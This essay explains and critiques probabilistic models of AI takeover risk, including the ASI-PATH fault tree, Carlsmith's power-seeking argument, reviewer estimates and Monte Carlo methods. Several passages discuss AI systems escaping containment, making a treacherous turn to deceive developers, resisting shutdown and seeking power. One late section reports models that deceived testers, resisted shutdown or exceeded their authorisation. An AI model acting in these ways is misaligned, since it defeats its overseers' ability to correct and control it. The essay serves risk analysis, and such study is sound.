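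**Human attempts at safe goals.** Bostrom argues that it is easier to give an AI a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than anything like human values. Goertzel, drawing on Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but points out that AIs are getting better at learning complicated things. Baum and colleagues add that nearly all humans have tolerable values but almost none could take over the world, so an AI may find it easier to acquire good values than the ability to take over. They admit that AI minds might be too different from human ones for the comparison to hold.

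**The AI's own choice of goals.** Bostrom expects an AI to protect its current goals, because a future version with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, centred on things such as joy, growth and choice. But he also thinks these values would probably be abstract enough to cover value systems that people today would find abhorrent.

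Baum and colleagues then estimated the probability of each condition under each man's view and weighted each view by how convincing they found it.

| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
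| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The probability used for each condition is the weighted average of the two views. For containment, that is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.51. The other three conditions are all set to 1, so the probability of catastrophe is

0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25.

Weighting Bostrom's and Goertzel's views equally gives 26%, Bostrom's alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Baum and colleagues inferred these numbers from the two men's writings, so the 51% is not Bostrom's own estimate of the risk.

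The 25% is also conditional, because three conditions were set to 1. It is the probability of catastrophe if takeoff is possible, somebody builds a self-improving seed AI, and nothing deters the result. Baum and colleagues thought the first and last of these were likely but that somebody building a seed AI was "by no means guaranteed". If the probability of that were 20%, the total would be 5%. They warn that they made the estimates with little effort, that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that allowing for positions neither man holds could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

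Given these caveats, the 25% is not evidence about the size of the risk, and the paper presents it mainly as an illustration. The model is more useful for finding which disagreement matters most. The paper doesn't include the following calculation, but it gives the figures needed. Suppose researchers settled one of the three disagreements and left the other two as they are.

| Disagreement settled | Total if Bostrom is right | Total if Goertzel is right |
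|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI would hide bad values | 30% | 25% |
| How hard it is for people to give an AI safe goals | 42% | 18% |
| Whether an AI would adopt safe goals by itself | 27% | 14% |

On these numbers, the difficulty of giving an AI safe goals is the best thing to study, because its estimate affects the total most and is the least certain of the three. Barrett and Baum had also identified goal safety as a key uncertainty, because they didn't know which combination of measures it required.

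Baum and colleagues recommend much further work, including formal surveys of more experts, estimates for the three conditions they set to 1, and tests of how the results change across the range of possible inputs. Their most specific question is about confinement. Cutting an AI off from the internet should make containment less likely to fail, but it may make human attempts to give it safe goals more likely to fail, because the AI would have less contact with people to learn their values from. Bostrom favours strong confinement, to the point of isolating the project's scientists. Goertzel thinks an AI is less likely to go wrong if it deals with many people as it develops.

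In Baum and colleagues' model, if strong confinement cut the probability of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.35 but raised the probability that human attempts fail from 0.55 to more than about 0.80, the total risk would increase. They don't estimate either effect. They suggest that developers might avoid most of the trade-off by giving the confined AI a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection to learn from.

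An answer that would change the total risk estimate isn't necessarily worth paying for. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum recommend a standard measure called the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker knew the answer beforehand. This sets an upper limit on what to spend on finding the answer. If a government would fund the same safety work whether Bostrom or Goertzel was right about goals, learning the answer is worth nothing for that decision, even though it could move the estimated risk from 18% to 42%.

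### Timing, feedback and partial failure

Barrett and Baum cite earlier risk research which found that the most useful product of such a model is often the thinking and discussion that go into it, rather than its output. ASI-PATH is a good example. To draw a fault tree, you have to choose between an AND gate and an OR gate, or admit that you can't, whereas in prose you can easily write that an AI needs safe goals, stable goals and openness to correction without deciding whether it needs all of them.

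However, Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods such as fault trees assume people can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption works for a reactor with well-understood components but suits AI poorly, because large language models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide their errors.

Timing is another problem. Barrett and Baum describe the risk as a race in which people must develop safety measures before they develop ASI. Suppose both are certain to exist by 2100. A tree with nodes only for whether each exists by then would give a risk of zero. But if each is equally likely to come first, and ASI without safety measures would cause a catastrophe, the risk is 50%. Delaying both by ten years wouldn't change the risk, but delaying only ASI would reduce it.

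The chapter addresses this by adding event trees, which work forwards from a starting point and branch into its possible outcomes. One has a branch, with a probability, for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which somebody might make the breakthrough that leads to ASI. A complete analysis would need something similar for safety measures, but models of those were less well developed, according to the chapter.

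The date also affects several conditions at once. Barrett and Baum note that an early seed AI might take off more slowly, which would make it easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to make it safe. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. If it arrives early, containment fails with probability 0.4 and goal safety with probability 0.8, and if it arrives late, these are reversed. The probability that both fail is 0.32 either way. An analyst who didn't know about the link would give each failure its average probability, 0.6, and multiply them to get 0.36, which is too high.

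A careless developer makes both failures more likely, so the error goes in the opposite direction, as it did when the two safeguards in the first section shared blind spots. Such errors can grow when the same hidden cause affects four or five conditions. A Bayesian network deals with this by representing the cause, such as the date or the developer's carefulness, as a node with arrows to everything it affects.

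Feedback is harder to include, because a fault tree has no loops. Covert action by security agencies against dangerous AI projects, which the companion chapter discusses, might slow a project down, but it could also make its leaders more determined and teach others to hide, making the next project harder to stop. Bayesian networks have no loops either. An analyst can get around this by adding a new set of nodes for each year, each influenced by the year before, but there are soon too many probabilities to estimate. Even for ordinary Bayesian networks, Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting good estimates from experts as one of the main limitations.

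Each node in a fault tree represents an event that either happens or doesn't. Containment that held for a year before failing would count as a failure, although a year might be long enough to correct the AI's goals. An ASI with almost the right values must be classed as either safe or unsafe. A Bayesian network would help because its nodes can have several states, such as "holds", "holds for a year" and "fails at once".

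The tree also doesn't easily cover more than one ASI. Baum and colleagues suggest multiple ASIs as a subject for future research, since people may have to avoid a catastrophe from every system that anyone launches. An analyst could draw one tree per system and join them with an OR gate, but the trees wouldn't be independent, because they would share the condition that takeoff is possible and the first ASI might prevent the rest.

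### Parts that have dated

The ASI-PATH preprint appeared in April 2016 and mentions the "recent" victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Much of the detail in the model's lower layers is now dated, but the top layers have aged well because the six conditions don't depend on how the AI works.

Whole brain emulation is one of the tree's two main routes to a seed AI, but nobody has emulated a human brain. The most capable AI systems in 2026 are large neural networks, trained mostly on text and computer code, which belong under "novel design". Someone drawing the tree now would probably make emulation a minor branch and divide novel design more finely. They might also doubt that "humans create a seed AI" is a single event. If AI systems gradually take over more of the work of AI research, a seed AI may not appear on any particular day, and there may be no single project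 for a review board to stop.

Developers now try to make an AI's goals safe mostly by training it with human or AI feedback and then testing it. This is closer to the branch for steering an AI's goals than to the one for mathematical proof, but most of it happens before release, not during a takeoff. Companies also routinely connect their systems to the internet and let millions of people use them, so confinement looks less like the normal starting point. The node for developers who use no containment therefore deserves more attention than it got in 2016.

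In the Bostrom–Goertzel model, the most doubtful input is the weight of 0.1 on the treacherous turn. Baum and colleagues chose it partly because the AIs of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but were "nowhere near capable of outwitting humans with a web of lies". That argument is much weaker now that AI systems converse fluently and write their own plans. Yet raising the weight to 0.5 moves the total only from 25% to 27%, because they assumed that a treacherous turn would raise the probability of containment failing from 0.5 to 0.6. If it raised that probability to 0.9 instead, the total with a weight of 0.5 would be 35%. Anyone updating the model should therefore put more effort into estimating how much harder a deceptive AI would be to contain than into estimating whether an AI could deceive its developers.

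## Multiplying a chain of conditional premises

Barrett and Baum set out six conditions for a catastrophe without assigning them probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose a different set of six conditions and gave each a probability. He multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

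His scenario doesn't require recursive self-improvement, a single dominant AI, or even an ASI. It requires AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
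- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An ASI would probably be one, but so might a much less capable system. He considers only misalignment in which problems with a system's objectives lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended. His 5% estimate therefore leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to seize power.

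### The six premises

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith doesn't argue for this figure. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on colleagues' research and expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute theirs.
2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong reasons to build them. Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very useful for many tasks. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work.
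3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Machine learning selects systems for how they behave in training, without giving developers direct control over their objectives. On the other hand, 50 years is a long time to make progress, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless the systems actively deceive their testers.
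4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. If the earlier premises hold, tempting but misaligned systems exist, and Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use them. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first, which would give people a chance to react.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from losing control of the world. Still, Carlsmith thinks the outlook would be dire by then.
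6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

The table multiplies the probabilities of the six premises in order. The last column shows what the product would be if one premise were certain and the other five kept their values.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
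|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing the values at random from distributions narrowed this range a little.

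The range is so wide because multiplication magnifies differences in the probabilities given to each premise. If all six premises had the same probability, 46% for each would give a total of 1%, and 86% would give 40%. Two people could both describe every premise as "uncertain but quite possible" and reach totals that differ by a factor of forty.

He also had two general doubts. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he discusses AI risk with most are friends and colleagues who are far more worried about it than most people. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers but found it difficult.

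As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones (35%), and misaligned systems disempower people on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems, and without those incentives fewer misaligned systems would be attractive to deploy. He also wrote versions that list the ways the argument could fail, which give a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement between versions is weak evidence that the 5% is sound, because he deliberately made them consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

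In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for individual premises. Doubling the probability he gave to either alignment difficulty or disempowerment, from 40% to 80%, would alone raise the total to 10%.

If APS systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, setting the timelines premise to 100% would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. This would be the right answer for someone who learned that the systems will be feasible by 2070 but nothing about when. In practice, people learn both together, and the date affects the other premises. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty covers both early arrivals, which leave little time for safety research, and late ones, which leave decades. Suppose the two are equally likely, with alignment difficulty at 60% for an early arrival and 20% for a late one. The average is still 40%, but the total is 12%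 if the systems arrive early and 4% if they arrive late. The 7.9% is therefore only an illustration, and someone who thinks APS systems are nearly here should reconsider all the later premises, not just the first.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* describes the claims as imprecise and asks for only a loose sense of what each reviewer believes. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews. The overall estimates run from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The middle two are 2% and 3.5%.

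In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked nearly the same questions of 21 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions. The table compares their figures with Carlsmith's and with those of six reviewers: the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

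| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
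| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer both gave 2% overall but disagreed about almost everything else. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070 but thought they would probably do great damage if misaligned. The engineer thought the systems would almost certainly arrive by then but that people would learn from small accidents in time to prevent large ones. If both learned that the systems would be feasible by 2070 and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to about 20%, while the engineer's would stay close to 2%.

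The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three. Their figures multiply to 42% for the first three, twice Carlsmith's 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then to stop them. All six figures multiply to 0.2%, less than the 1% they gave overall. The discrepancy needn't be a mistake, because their figures are medians, and multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products.

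Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about out-of-control AGI. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% risk from AGI that arrives by 2070, over a much longer period than Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith changed his mind a little in response. He didn't change it more because he found few of the written arguments persuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven, and had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. The first two reasons seem fair, but the third is harder to assess because he doesn't say how much disagreement he had expected.

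### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid arithmetic. Critics of Carlsmith's method argue that people misestimate these probabilities when asked for a long series of them, and that the errors mostly make the product too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

His example, summarised in van Gelder (2016), *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, is Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Trump won the nomination. That one result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the criticism of the method would hold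 even if he had lost.

A small invented model shows how large the error can be. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. A catastrophe requires three failures, each of which has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered separately, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. To get it from a chain, the analyst must recognise that each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. The conditional probabilities are then 50%, 82% and 89%, and

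0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365.

Few people would guess 82% and 89% without doing the calculation. It is much easier to say "assume the first premise is true" than to imagine everything else that would probably be true in that case.

Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain at each of n stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from dividing the argument into stages.

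Soares also tried both formats himself. With three premises, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. With six, his quick figures multiplied to 69%, although he was watching for the fallacy and expected his total to fall. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He may also have been allowing for routes outside the chain, so the fallacy doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.

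Carlsmith anticipated much of this in his report, warning that people may find it hard to update on earlier premises and may be reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding premises lowers the final probability. In reply to Soares, he argues that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should assign a high probability to being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, just after you win the lottery. Shortening the argument for such a claim would hide how much it assumes. He thinks the AI argument has at least two or three separate parts, since people have to build the systems and then fail to control them.

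If some hidden factor would make all the premises true together, Carlsmith suggests adding it as a separate premise. Silver, for example, could have asked whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated Trump's chances in each case. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for such factors include a very fast takeoff and general incompetence in how society responds. Adding such a premise would make the chain work more like a Bayesian network.

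#### Optional steps

Multiplying a chain of premises also gives too low a total if the catastrophe can happen without some of them. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, since somebody might build a misaligned system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. Soares would add more, though Carlsmith doubts that they make up close to half of the risk. The last three premises are hard to avoid, because in almost any scenario where misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity, it causes a trillion dollars of damage first.

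#### The opposite bias

Multiplying the conditions for survival instead of the conditions for catastrophe can raise the estimated risk. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Someone might assign these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that an equally cautious person could reach a 5% or 77.5% chance of catastrophe depending on which outcome has to satisfy all the conditions.

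Carlsmith replied that survival probably doesn't need all three. Humanity might have only 15 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This is the same objection about optional steps, applied to the argument for pessimism.

Long lists of alternatives can also inflate a risk estimate. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, points out that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many mutually exclusive routes to an event, the sum will be much too high. Ten routes at 5% each add up to 50%, but if the correct figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%. TFD adds that people rarely write out the sum, and are more likely to say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large number.

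The fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust the 5%, but it doesn't show what the right number is. A sensible check is to estimate the risk with two chains, one for catastrophe and one for survival, and investigate any gap between the two estimates. If the same person gets 5% from one and 77.5% from the other, at least one of their conditional probabilities must be badly wrong, or one of the chains must contain steps that aren't needed.

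In this case, the investigation leads to a factual disagreement about whether people would recover after a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thinks they might, so he gives the disempowerment premise 40%. Soares thinks very few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, so people would rarely get the warning, and he expects them to waste it if they did. He argues that COVID-19 was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and governments still haven't stopped the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island. He said he was considering revising the disempowerment premise because the two levels of damage might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

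### Would misaligned systems seek power?

Alignment difficulty and high-impact failures are the premises most specific to AI. Hadshar (2023) surveyed the research relevant to both in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and called it "concerning but inconclusive".

The evidence is strongest for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers asked for but not what they wanted. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and crash repeatedly, collecting points without finishing the race. In a more serious case, a US healthcare system used predicted costs to judge how ill patients were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which more capable AIs strayed further from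 what was intended when the stated goal was wrong, sometimes suddenly.

Hadshar found few examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. All of them were harmless and open to other interpretations. The experimental evidence for power-seeking itself was limited, but there were strong conceptual arguments and formal proofs. As of October 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. The review also drew on interviews with six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics.

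If specification gaming is common but mild, it only weakly supports Carlsmith's alignment premise, because a boat going in circles is very different from a system that would harm people to gain power. Much of the case therefore depends on the conceptual arguments and proofs, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes.

#### Thorstad's objection

The main conceptual argument is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Thorstad separates three claims:

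- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on the third claim, while its supporters mostly argue for the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but value other things too much to take it by force.

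A misaligned system wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would hardly take over the world. The argument requires systems with goals so wrong that pursuing them would outweigh, for the system, the harm of disempowering everyone, and Thorstad finds no example close to that. He also argues that the classic examples involve simple systems with crude goals, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

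The chatbot test is the weakest part of the paper. It uses GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and which Thorstad calls far from the best model. More importantly, a system can know what people consider wrong without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it, so we should expect a reassuring answer from either a safe system or a deceptive one.

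#### The power-seeking theorems

Thorstad's criticism of the formal proofs is stronger. He focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which later proofs extend. Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Roughly, they show that if one choice leaves more options open than another, it is at least as good under most ways of distributing the same set of rewards among the states.

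In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room where it can choose between two states and stay in either. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With more states in the room, the proportion would be higher.

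Turner and colleagues take this as a reason to expect agents to resist shutdown, and they conjecture that agents will often gather resources at other agents' expense. The first of Thorstad's three replies is that resisting shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity, and the theorem doesn't connect the two.

His second reply is that designers could easily reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. If a clever agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

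Finally, real agents don't get their values by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Most ways of rearranging his values would favour some crime against her, since there are many he could commit, but this doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others, as training does for an AI.

These replies show that the theorem is not a good forecast of what trained systems will want. They also weaken Hadshar's case, which counted the formal proofs as a reason to expect power-seeking. But the third reply depends on what training actually produces, which is the subject of Carlsmith's alignment premise. Thorstad thinks even an imperfect system with imperfect training would learn that disempowering humanity is wrong. People who think alignment is likely to be difficult doubt that current training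 reliably instils such values rather than the appearance of them.

#### What the objection does to the chain

Carlsmith's argument may also need only a weaker version of Thorstad's third claim. His premise is that *some* deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, not that a wide range of agents will. He also counts the combined damage from many systems, so no single system has to aim at disempowering humanity. If companies deploy thousands of different systems, a few bad ones might be enough, although the well-behaved majority could help people stop them.

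Showing that an argument fails also doesn't show that its conclusion is unlikely. Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40%, so he doesn't treat instrumental convergence as proven. If someone lowered that figure to 20% after reading Thorstad's paper, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. In his review, Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1%, which requires positive reasons to think that alignment will be easy. The moral understanding of language models is one such reason, but it can't support a figure that low.

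### Which premises newer evidence affects

Most AI progress in 2025 and 2026 is relevant to the premises about timelines and incentives. Companies now invest heavily in AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and these agents can write software and find security flaws with little supervision. An updated estimate would probably put timelines well above 65%. Most of Carlsmith's doubt about incentives came from the possibility that businesses would have little use for planning agents, which now looks much less likely. But even raising both premises to 100% would bring the total only to 9.9% if the other four stayed the same. Faster progress could increase the risk further only by changing the later premises, for example by leaving less time for safety research.

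Evidence on alignment difficulty and high-impact failures is more mixed. Language models are mostly cooperative in ordinary use, which supports Thorstad. But researchers and developers have reported models that deceived their testers or resisted shutdown in experiments, and agents that exceeded their authorisation. Hadshar's finding of no public examples is therefore out of date, although people disagree about whether such behaviour shows a desire for power or just a badly specified task. None of these incidents has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage.

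A small accident can also raise the probability of one premise and lower that of another, because it is evidence that alignment is hard but also gives people a warning. If a series of incidents raised the probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 60%, and the public reaction lowered the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 27%, the total would still be about 5%. The estimate therefore depends as much on how governments and companies respond to these incidents as on the incidents themselves.

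The catastrophe premise is the least likely to change with new evidence, because it is partly a judgement about what makes a future good. Carlsmith gave it 95% and the superforecasters 40%, and neither figure depends much on how AI systems behave in tests. Replacing 95% with 40% more than halves the total.

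## Carrying uncertainty in the inputs through to the result

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six point estimates, each a single number that stands in for a much vaguer opinion. A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each number with a range but keeps the model's structure fixed.

### From a point estimate to a distribution

Each input first needs a distribution, which sets how likely each value is. For probabilities, analysts often use beta distributions, which only cover values between 0 and 1. Two beta distributions can both average 40% even if one is concentrated between 25% and 55% and the other near 0% and 100%. For a chain of premises, the simulation then draws one value from each distribution, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

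An invented chain of six premises is simple enough to work out exactly. Each premise's probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, independently of the others. The average for each is 0.6, so multiplying point estimates gives 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

| Premises at 0.9 | Share of runs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
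| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |

About two-thirds of the runs give 2% or less, because a low draw halves the product relative to the point estimate, while a high draw raises it by only half. But a few runs give very high results, and the average over all runs is still 4.7%.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow applied this method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. The essay was an entry in a competition in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI.

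Froolow kept Carlsmith's structure of six multiplied probabilities but replaced the timelines premise, because the fund's question already assumed AGI. The new premise is that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, because the essay dealt only with AI that is out of control.

The inputs came from a survey of 42 people, recruited through online communities that discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. The average answers ranged from 57% for the premise that AI would go on to disempower humanity to 97% for strong incentives to build AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. When Froolow asked the same people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

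Froolow then simulated 5,000 respondents by picking one real answer at random for each question. One of them might combine a pessimist's answer on alignment with an optimist's on disempowerment. Multiplying each simulated respondent's answers together gave a risk below 3% for about 51% of them, and 50% or higher for about 5%. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Froolow gave as the best estimate of the risk. The essay's main claim was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

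Even if we accept the method, the claim that the risk is "more probably than not" below 3% depends on whose estimates are used. Froolow repeated the simulation with only the self-described experts' estimates, and again with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In both cases, only 35% to 40% of the results were below 3%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* presents these checks as support because the results were still lopsided, but they contradict the claim about 3%.

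### Which average is the probability?

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 20% risk. The arithmetic mean of the risks is 10.05% and the geometric mean is 1.4%.

We can test which mean to bet on by replacing the two possible worlds with a thousand machines, half with a 0.1% chance of failing and half with a 20% chance. On average, 0.5 of the safer machines and 100 of the others will fail, which is 10.05% of the total, the arithmetic mean of the two chances. An insurer who used the geometric mean, about 1.4%, would charge £1.40 to insure each machine for £100, collect £1,400 and pay out about £10,050.

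The geometric mean also breaks the rules of probability. In the same example, the geometric mean of the chances of survival, 99.9% and 80%, is 89.4%. Added to 1.4%, this makes only 90.8%. Froolow actually avoided this problem by averaging odds and converting the result back to a probability. That gives 1.6% for catastrophe and 98.4% for survival, but the insurer would still go bankrupt. (The match with Froolow's headline figure is a coincidence.)

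Froolow's results rule out 1.6% as a betting probability. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. That mean would have made little difference to the Future Fund, which counted a change as major if it took the estimate below 7% or above 35%.

The fall from 18.7% came from changing the averaging method, not from allowing for uncertainty. When inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, as in the table above. Froolow got 18.7% by averaging the answers to each question by their odds and then multiplying those averages. Multiplying ordinary averages instead gives 9.7%, almost the same as the simulation. The rest of the fall came from using a geometric mean for the results.

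#### Froolow's defence

In reply to critics, Froolow said that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the distribution mattered more than any average. An arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.99%, although the second expresses far more confidence. Many forecasters average odds geometrically when they combine several people's forecasts of one event, but averaging over possible worlds is a different task and requires the arithmetic mean.

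Froolow also gave the analogy of a buyer who is told that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses in the area wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance, and the others have a 1% chance. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying. Froolow argued that funders should likewise put more effort into finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low, and prepare a strategy for each case.

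This is good advice, but it doesn't justify the 1.6%. For the houses to average 10%, about 18% of them must have bad wiring. Until the owner finds out whether their house is one of them, a fair premium is 10% of the sum insured, whereas the geometric mean would put it at about 2%.

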